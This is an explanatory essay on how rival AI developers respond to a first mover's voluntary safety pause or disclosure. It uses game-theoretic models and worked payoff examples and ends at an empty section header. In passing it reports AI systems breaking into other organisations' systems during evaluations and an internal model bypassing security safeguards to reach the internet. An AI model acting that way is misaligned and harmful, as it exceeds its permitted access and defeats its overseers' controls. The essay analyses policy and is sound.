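# How rivals respond to a first mover's voluntary safety restraint or disclosure

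## What does it mean to hold back or disclose first, and how can rivals respond?

On 30 November 2026, the AI developer Anthropic said it had put off training its next model until at least January to work on safety and security (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Its competitors had to decide whether to slow down too, carry on as before, or use the time to get ahead.

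When a firm or state limits itself for the sake of safety, its rivals must choose how to respond. Rivals have faced this choice over weapons, industrial hazards and risky research, and since 2019 over AI models. The first mover is the actor that holds back or discloses first, even if it is not the most advanced. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a good example from a company that is not in the lead still encourages others to follow, but less strongly.

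Restraint means voluntarily delaying, limiting or forgoing an action for the sake of safety, which gives rivals time. Disclosure means voluntarily publishing safety findings, incidents or capability measurements, which gives rivals information. Even a selfish actor may have reason to do either when the risk is shared, meaning that harm caused by one competitor would fall on all of them. Whether the first mover benefits then depends a good deal on how rivals respond.

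### Forms of restraint and what they cost

An AI developer can first hold back at training. Pretraining, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a large language model, gives the model its basic abilities, so delaying it delays everything that follows. A delay also reduces the developer's lead over rivals. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Developers seldom stop all work during a delay. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which it says recovers some of the lost time, as UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

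A developer can also finish a model and withhold its release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has done this too, pausing the general release of new advanced models. Withholding a model loses revenue, and customers can go elsewhere. It can also shrink the developer's lead. Amodei wrote that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June 2026 had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. But the developer can still use the withheld model internally.

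A developer can take the milder step of limiting access, either by admitting only selected users or by switching off functions it thinks are dangerous, and still earn some revenue. These limits protect nobody if outsiders get in anyway. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

The least visible form of restraint is a limit on internal use. A new model can help build its successor, so a company that sells nothing may still be speeding up. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable, and it exempts safety work from the wait. The wait slows research, and the effect grows as models take over more of the research. Rivals can learn little about the first mover's pace from a lack of product releases.

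These costs are gross figures, and the first mover recovers some of them. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. Amodei also says that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit. He asks people who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

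### Forms of disclosure and what they cost

A first mover usually gives up less by publishing a safety method than by making other disclosures, because it wants rivals to use the method. It loses little besides exclusive use. Amodei considers this part of what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete on safety and copy one another's good practices.

Reporting an incident harms a company more, because it damages the company's name and can bring lawsuits and investigations. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on 30 July 2026 that its systems had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google reported similar break-ins on 18 September, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them. It is hard to call Google's report voluntary. The same is true when a company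 lists a risk in a share prospectus because securities law requires it to.

Rivals can learn from capability measurements how far along the first mover is and how fast it is moving. NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that OpenAI had decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. Critics can also use such figures against the company that releases them. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, examine its internal data, and METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News then ran the headline *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), which Anthropic would have avoided if it had not given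 METR access.

### What a rival can do

Matching means the rival gives up something comparable. If the first mover delays a large training run by six weeks, a rival matches it by delaying a run of its own for about as long. Partial matching means making a smaller or different kind of sacrifice, such as continuing to train but holding back a release, or publishing figures the rival would rather keep private.

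A rival can endorse restraint in words while giving up almost nothing. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as Republic World recalls in *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. When a rival makes such a statement, nobody can tell whether a sacrifice will follow or the statement will take its place.

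Indifference and exploitation are easy to confuse because the rival carries on with its business in both cases. An indifferent rival keeps to its plans, while one that exploits the step changes them in response, by bringing a launch forward, pursuing customers the first mover has left waiting, or using the published information in its own products. Exploitation need not involve ill will, since a sales team that notices a gap in the market will fill it.

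Finally, rivals can attack the first mover's motives. If the public sees a delay as a marketing stunt, a rival can ignore it without consequence. Most of the attacks on Anthropic's delay came from bystanders, but they show the form the argument takes. The co-founder of an AI video start-up complained that rules aimed at the leading developers would let those companies write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source. Tech Trenches links the timing of Anthropic's warnings to its product launches and financing, but concedes that it cannot prove the timing was deliberate.

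A rival can respond in several of these ways at once. It may publicly praise the step, match an easy part of it, and speed up work on its next model, so recording only the praise would misrepresent its response.

### Best responses and three kinds of game

A few terms from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, help explain why one rival matches a first mover's restraint or disclosure and another exploits it. A best response is the choice that serves one side best given what the other is doing. If one flatmate always cooks at seven, the other's best response may be to cook at eight. In an equilibrium, every side is giving its best response, so nobody gains by changing course alone. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain, and driving on the right is one in France. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone involved.

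In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. For example, suppose two pizzerias on one street both hand out discount coupons. Either would lose customers by stopping alone, but both would earn more if both stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game to an experiment in early 1950, in which colleagues of its inventors played it a hundred times in a row. If two developers face each other only once in this game, the first mover's restraint doesn't change the rival's best response, which is to race.

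In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains and racing if the other races. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes two hunters who can bring down a stag only together. Either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who keeps waiting for the stag after the partner leaves gets nothing. *Making Good Choices*, a textbook on practical reasoning, uses the more familiar example of group work that succeeds only if everyone contributes. The game has two equilibria, one in which everyone cooperates and one in which nobody does, and doubt about the others keeps people in the worse one. OpenAI has described a similar uncertainty, saying that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers follow comparable standards, as NDTV Profit reports. In this game a first mover's restraint can do real good, provided that the rival believes it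 will last.

In Chicken, by contrast, each side prefers to race if the other restrains and to restrain if the other races. When two cars meet on a lane too narrow for both, each driver wants the other to reverse, but a driver who sees that the other will not budge does better to reverse than to stay stuck. Once one car reverses, the other drives on. A developer might reason in the same way if it thought that one reckless company was tolerable but two would cause a disaster. It would then see a competitor's caution as room to go faster.

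Many real decisions are matters of degree, such as how much to spend on safety or how long to test. Economists call such actions strategic complements if one side doing more makes the other want to do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to do less. Dressing up for a party is a complement, because people dress up when they expect others to. Clearing snow from a shared path is a substitute, because the more one neighbour shovels, the less the other wants to. Restraint is a complement in a stag hunt and a substitute in chicken.

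Amodei's "Race to the Top" argument is in effect that caution is a complement, meaning that one developer's caution makes its rivals more cautious. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic's example leads others to improve their safety practices, but he objects that Anthropic's position near the front also leads them to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead accelerates the field. The net effect could go either way, and neither writer offers a measurement that would settle it.

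People also disagree about which game AI developers are in. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the winner's chance of losing control of its own AI is low, and a stag hunt once that chance is high enough, given how bad the disaster would be compared with the prize. If that is right, the same six-week delay could tempt a rival to push ahead if it thinks the danger is small, but reassure it if it thinks the danger is large.

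### Why responses are hard to measure

When one developer slows down a few weeks after another, it may be following the first mover's example or acting for its own reasons. In September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models the same month. But Lotz reports that OpenAI acted after one of its internal models bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. An incident like that would probably have stopped the training whatever Anthropic had said.

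Sometimes a first mover and its rivals are reacting to the same problem. Between 21 July and 18 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that its AI had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU. Each announcement may have made the next one easier. Alternatively, similar models may have misbehaved in similar ways in similar tests, and each company may have reported what it found or what reporters were about to find. The first announcement may also have led other companies to search their own records. In that case, they would have been responding to news of a hazard, and the first mover's disclosure would have mattered only because it brought them that news.

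Nobody can observe what the rival would have done if the first mover had carried on as usual. OpenAI published proposals for limits on superintelligence a few hours after Anthropic announced its delay. The proposals built on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist had published on 22 November, according to People Matters in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, which suggests that the thinking was already under way. But Anthropic's share prospectus had mentioned the training delay on 26 October, as Tech Trenches points out, so an attentive competitor could have known of it for a month. What counts as before or after the first move therefore depends on which date one chooses for that move.

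Schedules are mostly secret, which makes it even harder to tell whether a company has held back or a rival has responded. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. One reader who commented on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Similarly, a rival's delay that looks like matching may be ordinary slippage, and a burst of launches that looks like exploitation may have been planned all year. Freedom Bunker contrasts Anthropic's delay with Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. All four came out before Amodei's essay, so they suggest that Google kept going but are hardly any evidence that it took advantage of the delay.

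The test for a claim of reciprocation is what the rival gave up, when it did so, and whether it would have done so anyway. The first question distinguishes rivals that matched the first mover's step from those that only praised it. The second rules out steps that the rival took before it could have known of the first mover's. The third is the hardest to answer, and the best evidence is usually indirect, such as a plan that predates the first move, an accident of the rival's own, or the conduct of a similar competitor that had no first mover to respond to. Laboratory experiments can settle this third question by assigning cooperative opponents at random, but historical cases never have random assignment. Claims of exploitation need the same test, except that the first question becomes what the rival gained.

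OpenAI's pause of September 2026 meets most of this test. The company gave up training time at what it called a "real competitive cost", in the same month as Amodei's appeal. The pause fails the last part of the test because OpenAI also had an incident of its own to deal with. It is therefore good evidence of restraint but poor evidence that OpenAI was reciprocating.

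## When does a rival gain more by matching restraint than by exploiting it?

A developer that keeps going while a competitor pauses improves its chance of winning but adds to a danger that threatens everyone, including itself. It gains more by matching the pause when the harm it expects from the added danger outweighs the benefit of a better chance of winning. Game theorists who have modelled this trade-off reach different conclusions about whether restraint spreads, largely because they make different assumptions about how the danger grows as more developers race.

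### A worked example

Suppose two equally strong developers each choose whether to race or to restrain. Each one's payoff is

(1 − r) × w × V − r × L

where r is the probability of a disaster that ruins both, w is the developer's chance of winning if there is no disaster, V is the value of the prize and L is the loss from a disaster. The numbers that follow are invented. The prize is worth 100. The disaster probability is 0.02 if nobody races, 0.15 if one developer races and 0.20 if both do. Developers that make the same choice have an even chance of winning, while a lone racer wins 70% of the time.

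In the first case, each developer loses 50 if there is a disaster. If both restrain, each expects 0.98 × 0.5 × 100 = 49 from the prize and loses 0.02 × 50 = 1 to the risk of disaster, which leaves 48. A lone racer expects 0.85 × 0.7 × 100 = 59.5, minus 0.15 × 50 = 7.5, which leaves 52. Its restrained competitor gets 25.5 − 7.5 = 18. If both race, each gets 40 − 10 = 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by racing whatever the other does (52 beats 48, and 30 beats 18), yet both do better if they both restrain (48 each) than if they both race (30 each).

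The table gives the same calculation for two other cases. Each entry is the expected prize minus the expected loss.

| What the two developers do | L = 50, risk with one racer 0.15 | L = 150, risk with one racer 0.15 | L = 150, risk with one racer 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (payoff to each) | 49 − 1 = 48 | 49 − 3 = 46 | 49 − 3 = 46 |
| One races (payoff to the racer) | 59.5 − 7.5 = 52 | 59.5 − 22.5 = 37 | 63 − 15 = 48 |
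| One races (payoff to the other) | 25.5 − 7.5 = 18 | 25.5 − 22.5 = 3 | 27 − 15 = 12 |
| Both race (payoff to each) | 40 − 10 = 30 | 40 − 30 = 10 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |

Raising the loss to 150 changes the rival's best response. If the first mover restrains, the rival now gets 46 by restraining too and only 37 by racing. If the first mover races, the rival gets 10 by racing and 3 by restraining. This is a stag hunt, and a first mover that stops racing can lift both sides from 10 to 46 if the rival believes it has stopped. The rival does better by restraining as long as it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that the first mover will restrain.

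The last column keeps the loss at 150 and lowers the disaster probability with one racer from 0.15 to 0.10. If the first mover restrains, the rival now gets 48 by racing and 46 by restraining, so it races. If the first mover races, the rival gets 12 by restraining and 10 by racing, so it restrains. The game has become chicken, and the first mover's restraint causes the rival to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival races either way, and the first mover's restraint raises the rival's payoff from 30 to 52.

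The rival's response depends on how much danger the second racer adds compared with the first. A rival that races is the second racer if the first mover is also racing, and the only racer if the first mover restrains. In the stag hunt, the first racer adds 13 percentage points of risk and the second adds 5, so the rival adds more risk by racing when the first mover restrains. In chicken, the first racer adds 8 points and the second adds 10, so the rival adds less risk by racing when the first mover restrains.

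With these numbers, the game is chicken only for a narrow range of losses. If the risk with one racer is 0.10, that range is 130 to 175. Whatever the first mover does, the rival races if the loss is below that range and restrains if it is above. If the risk with one racer is 0.15, the game is a stag hunt for losses from about 81 to 290.

A rival's incentive to race also depends on the size of the head start it would gain. If a lone racer won 90% of the time instead of 70%, the stag hunt would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoff from racing alone would be 54 and the payoff from mutual restraint would still be 46. A short delay should therefore tempt a rival less than a long one, since it reduces the first mover's chance of winning by less.

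Restraint can reduce the danger even when a rival exploits it. In the chicken example, the probability of disaster falls from 20% if both race to 10% if the first mover drops out. The first mover also does slightly better, with a payoff of 12 instead of 10, although the rival gains far more.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view, common among people who favour racing, that each side does best by racing whatever the other does. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically important tasks. The paper sets out the pro-racing view as a payoff table, then argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than they look and that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well.

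*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, works out exactly when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace, and one of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to develop it receives A and the other receives B. A country at the baseline pace has a chance x, below one half, of beating a country that accelerates. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophic risk.

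Accelerating against a cautious country raises the chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The gain is therefore worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the price is c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the left side is smaller than c, the game is a stag hunt. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × 80 = 16, and a country will match its rival's caution if the shared cost is above 16. If the runner-up received 60, the threshold would fall to 8. A developer that expects to share in the benefits of a rival's success therefore has less reason to exploit the rival's restraint.

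Abraham and colleagues also let the countries keep to one pace over many rounds, earning something in each round until AGI arrives. Caution can then be an equilibrium even when the one-off gain from accelerating exceeds the shared cost, if the cautious pace earns more in the meantime. With the same numbers and a shared cost of 10, accelerating has a net advantage of 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution has to earn about 0.67 more per round to cancel that advantage. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 6 more. A rival that thinks AGI is close therefore has less reason to match a pause.

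*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the probability of disaster above which a side does better to match a rival's pause than to build alone. If both sides pause, each gets zero. A side that builds alone either wins, which is worth W, or loses control of its AI, which causes a disaster with harm D. It therefore does better to pause when the chance of losing control exceeds W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, have both put the probability of disaster at 10% or more.

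The post is a reply to writers such as Hunter Ash, who claims that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. Under the post's formula, the threshold reaches 50% only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. Some decision-makers may see the stakes that way. One reader pointed out that an individual might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost for ever, which would raise the value of winning, and with it the threshold.

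Leopold Aschenbrenner, another writer quoted in the post, argues that any agreement would be unstable in a tight race because each side would fear that the other was about to break out. The threshold does not address this problem, and showing that the game is a stag hunt does not remove the fear.

Both models also rule out a game of chicken by assumption. Abraham and colleagues charge the same cost whether one country accelerates or both do, and in the post the risk depends only on whether the winner loses control. The second racer therefore adds no danger, so a country facing a racer always prefers to race. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country increased the risk. The post's author similarly concedes in the comments that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, each side would prefer to pause whatever the other did, over some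 range of high probabilities.

### Why others may undo a unilateral cut

Hoel's *Global environmental problems* (1991) presents a well-known climate economics model in which one country cuts its emissions further than its own interest requires. In the model, other countries respond to this restraint by emitting more, so total emissions fall by less than the country's own cut, or even rise.

An invented example shows how the partial offset arises. Two countries each emit 10 units. For either country, emitting one more unit is worth 30 minus its own emissions, and the harm it suffers from that unit equals the two countries' total emissions. At 10 units each, both figures are 20, so neither country gains by changing. Now one country cuts its emissions to 6. The total drops to 16, so an extra unit harms the other country by only 16 while still being worth 20. The other country therefore increases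 its emissions until the two figures are equal again, at 12 units. The total is now 18, so the increase has offset half of the original 4-unit cut.

The offset occurs because each extra unit does more harm when the total is already high. The same would hold for AI if a second racer added more danger than the first, as in the chicken example. This is possible, because two racing developers may push each other into skipping tests that either would have run alone. But if each racer had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, two racers would produce a 19% risk, and the second would add slightly less than the first. Game theory cannot settle which pattern is closer to the truth, because that depends on how AI disasters would happen.

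A rival may also speed up for commercial reasons. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) divides a country's response to other countries' emissions cuts into free riding, carbon leakage and an income effect. Free riding is the offset that Hoel described. Leakage happens when polluting production moves to countries that have not cut their emissions, and the income effect arises because a country's income affects how much it will pay for a cleaner environment. AI has a close counterpart to leakage. When a developer withholds a model, its customers may move to a rival, which then expands even though its view of the danger has not changed.

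### Speed, safety and the number of competitors

Research on AI racing builds on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. The paper concludes that the danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to one another, and when they know more about one another. The model explains why teams cut corners but, as Abraham and colleagues point out, not why they invest in the race to begin with.

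*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays a firm's arrival at AGI, which reduces its chance of getting there first.

In this model, if one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work. A firm facing a slower competitor is more likely to win, so it has more to lose if its own system fails. It can also move resources to safety while giving up less of its chance of coming first. The first mover sometimes benefits too, because the whole race becomes safer.

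This result depends on several assumptions. Firms must believe that coming first is enormously valuable and that the risk of catastrophe is shared. Speed and safety must also draw on the same resources, because a firm that could improve safety without giving up speed would have no need to slow down. The commitment must be credible too, because rivals would keep racing if they expected the first mover to shift its resources back to speed. The model also has firms decide once and for all, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, so it leaves out any response to a competitor that later breaks its word.

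Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the same industry resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until the market passes a critical size, beyond which they race even though they expect achieving it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

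If the loss in the worked example is raised to 250 and the risk with one racer stays at 0.15, each developer expects −10 when both race. A developer that stops alone expects −12, so neither stops. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls conditions of this kind the "suicide region" and concludes that racing is the only rational strategy there. That conclusion would be wrong in this example, because a developer gets 44 if both restrain and only 22 if it races alone. Although both developers are racing at an expected loss, each would match a pause that it trusted.

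This affects how to interpret a developer that asks for regulation while spending billions on the race. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that such calls need not be purely public-spirited, since a common rule relieves firms of pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. The model also suggests that a government could move first by running a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, which could encourage private competitors to be more careful.

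### How much would rivals slow down?

Even when rivals respond in the right direction, the response may be small. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of the response in a model of three developers. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, each uses 50%, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would cut the share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the probability to 6%.

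These are calculations from a scenario, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range.

Gan then holds one developer at the 0.06% share and lets the other two respond. They cut their research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-percentage-point drop is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. The rivals' response accounts for only about 4 of those points, because by Gan's formula the probability would have fallen to about 61% even if they had stayed at 50%. Rivals respond less to milder restraint, cutting only to 46% if the first mover cuts to 10%.

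To explain why rivals don't slow down further, Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the cumulative risk before a developer accepts it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, which reflects only impatience. A racing developer demands 8.3 points. Impatience again accounts for 0.25, and another 0.5 arises because each developer counts only its own third of the harm that its speed causes, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the commercial prize. Gan did not measure that last figure. It depends on his assumption that developers spend 50% on research, which he used to set the strength of the contest in the model.

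The contest and the hazard externality reinforce each other, so the share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which one Gan removes first. If he removes the contest first, 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule disappears. If he removes the externality first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65%, but it falls to 44% when he starts from a catastrophe probability of 25% instead of 75%.

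Rivals may even speed up in response to a small cut. A first mover's restraint improves its rivals' chances of winning, and this has two opposite effects. Extra speed now does more for a rival's chances, because the contest has become closer to an even one between the remaining competitors. But the rival also has more to lose from a catastrophe. Gan finds that, starting from a position in which all developers are equal, the second effect is stronger only if

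Π/B > N(N − 2)

Here Π is the prize for winning, B is what each developer keeps whether or not it wins, and N is the number of developers. With two developers the right side is zero, so the rival always slows down. The threshold rises with the number of developers, so the prize must be worth more than three times B when there are three and more than eight times B when there are four. Gan's main case has three developers and a prize of exactly three times B, so rivals do not respond to a very small cut and slow down only after a large one.

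A bigger prize makes a rival more likely to slow down in reply, but it also makes everyone race faster from the start. When Gan raises the prize from half of the industry's total value, as in the main case, to three-quarters, all three developers spend the maximum 95% on research. A developer might therefore slow down in response to a competitor's restraint and still move faster than it would have with a smaller prize.

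Rivals can also match a first mover's safety work without slowing down. In Gan's model, if every developer raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing developers stop using computing power to serve customers and raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%, whereas it would fall to 4.1% if a common rule also limited capability research. Developers in the model also speed up when safety methods improve. If safety research became 25% more productive, the probability would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% once developers sped up.

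## Can the threat of renewed racing keep restraint in place?

A rival that would exploit a pause in a one-time contest may match it if it expects to compete with the first mover for years, because the first mover can start racing again. This threat works only if the rival cares enough about what happens later and cannot win before the first mover responds.

### How patient a rival must be

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer gets 48 if both restrain and 30 if both race, while a lone racer gets 52. Suppose they play this game every quarter, with these payoffs each time. The first mover restrains until it sees the rival race, then races forever, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Compared with continued restraint, the rival gains 4 in the quarter it first races and loses 18 in every later quarter.

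How much the later losses matter depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight the rival gives to a payoff one period later. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 100 next quarter is worth 90 today. Continued restraint is worth 48/(1 − δ) to the rival, and cheating is worth 52 + 30δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

22δ ≥ 4

so δ must be at least 4/22, or about 0.18. Even a very impatient rival would meet this condition.

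The condition is stricter if the first mover is slow to notice cheating. A rival that cheats collects 52 in every quarter that its racing stays hidden, so with a delay of k quarters the requirement becomes δᵏ ≥ 4/22. The discount factor then has to be at least 0.65 for a delay of four quarters and 0.87 for a delay of twelve. A firm that discounts future profits by 10% a year has a quarterly factor of about 0.98, which easily meets both requirements. But δ must also include the chance that the contest ends. If a third company has a one-in-five chance each quarter of overtaking both developers, δ cannot exceed 0.8, which is enough for the four-quarter delay but not for the twelve-quarter one.

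The first mover must also be willing to carry out the threat. In a prisoner's dilemma it is, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. In the earlier chicken example, if the rival races, the first mover would get 10 by racing and 12 by restraining, so the rival may doubt that it would retaliate.

### When a cheat can win outright

The calculation above has no final quarter. If both developers know which quarter is the last, neither has a reason to show restraint in it, because nothing comes afterwards. Each then expects the other to race in the last quarter whatever happens, so the threat of renewed racing can't deter either of them from racing in the quarter before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter, back to the first.

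The threat also weakens when the race has no known end date but cheating might end it. Suppose a rival that cheats has a 10% chance of winning outright in the first quarter. If it wins, it earns 100 a quarter from then on, and the first mover can no longer punish it. Nobody wins while both restrain. The cheat's expected payoff in later quarters rises from 30 to 37, and the discount factor needed for restraint rises from 0.18 to 0.27. A 20% chance of winning raises the required discount factor to 0.50. Above about 26%, no rival is patient enough to keep restraining, because its expected payoff in the quarters after cheating exceeds the 48 a quarter it earns under mutual restraint.

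### Pacing development to safety research

The danger may fall while developers wait, because safety research may catch up. Fudenberg and Koh model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, shortly after Amodei's first appeal for a slower pace. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing), and each firm's capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between zero and one, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The rate of disaster may rise with the firm's distance above the threshold.

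Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β, so both earn more if they advance together. The firms can pace, which means advancing at speed g along the threshold without risk, or race past it.

Whether pacing lasts depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual rate. They compare it with two cutoffs:

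- Below (1 − g)(α − β), which is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between that figure and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The upper figure is the growth that a firm gives up if it slows down while its rival races.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not, because a leader gains by slowing down briefly even against a rival that never does.

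The middle range resembles a stag hunt. One of the paper's examples sets α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. One firm is at the safety threshold with a small lead. If the leader races, its payoff is 0.345 per unit of its initial profit. If it slows to the pace of safety research, it gets 0.340 if the rival keeps racing after catching up. The same formulas give the leader 0.370 if the rival slows down once it catches up. Slowing down therefore risks 0.005 for a possible gain of 0.025, and is worth trying if the leader sees at least a 17% chance that the rival will reciprocate.

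In this equilibrium, the rival races until it catches up, then slows down. A rival that gains ground during a pause may therefore still be willing to cooperate, but the leader can find out only by giving up its lead. If safety research is too far behind, the leader will not do so, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth while the existing danger continued.

Firms can also sustain pacing in the middle range with a grim trigger, under which any departure from pacing leads them to race forever. This works if each firm would rather pace forever than race forever at every level of capability they will reach. Faster safety research, a higher hazard and greater patience all make pacing easier to sustain. Below the lower cutoff, if the firms also discount the future heavily enough, no threat can stop two equally capable firms from racing once they reach the threshold.

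The model's weak point is its treatment of the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know where the threshold is and that it rises at the same speed however they spend their resources. Real developers disagree about how safe a given AI model is, so a firm could sincerely pace itself to where it thinks the threshold is while its competitor thinks the firm has already passed it.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

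Developers often use a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh's analysis includes a case with a fixed lag between development and release, which lets a firm race unseen until the lag has passed. Its rival then races too, but because both now move at full speed, the first firm keeps a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − g.

At hazards in the middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the same parameters and a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula gives a maximum lag of 0.61 units of time, while a disaster in a race would take 1.1 units on average to arrive. At a hazard of 0.6, the maximum lag falls to 0.09 units, even though the average time to disaster rises to 1.7 units. Hidden progress is therefore most harmful to pacing where racing is only slightly worse than pacing. Once the hazard reaches the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing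 at any lag.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access). They also assume that a model creates no danger before its release. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's pause of September 2026, because the model that bypassed its safeguards was internal.

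A delay in detecting the first mover's restraint matters, just as a delay in detecting the rival's cheating does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop developing but cannot restart. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither continues past the point where the extra profit from developing against a stopped rival no longer justifies the risk. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

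That point can still come late. In one of the paper's examples, firms that split the market evenly whatever they do stop at a technology level of about 1.0. Under the same formulas, the leading firm stops between 1.9 and 3.5 if the firms compete for market share.

If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. A firm that stopped alone would lose ground while its rival kept adding to the danger, and it would have to survive until the rival noticed. If firms learn of a stop sooner, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would rather stop second and waits for confirmation that the other has stopped.

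Firms may also suspect that their rival will never stop. In a version of the model where each firm would prefer to stop at once if the other did, low trust leads to disaster in every equilibrium, while intermediate trust allows either an immediate stop or an endless race. At intermediate trust, faster news can at first make an immediate stop impossible to sustain, because a firm loses little by waiting for confirmation. An immediate stop becomes possible again only when news is faster still.

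### How mistakes unravel reciprocity

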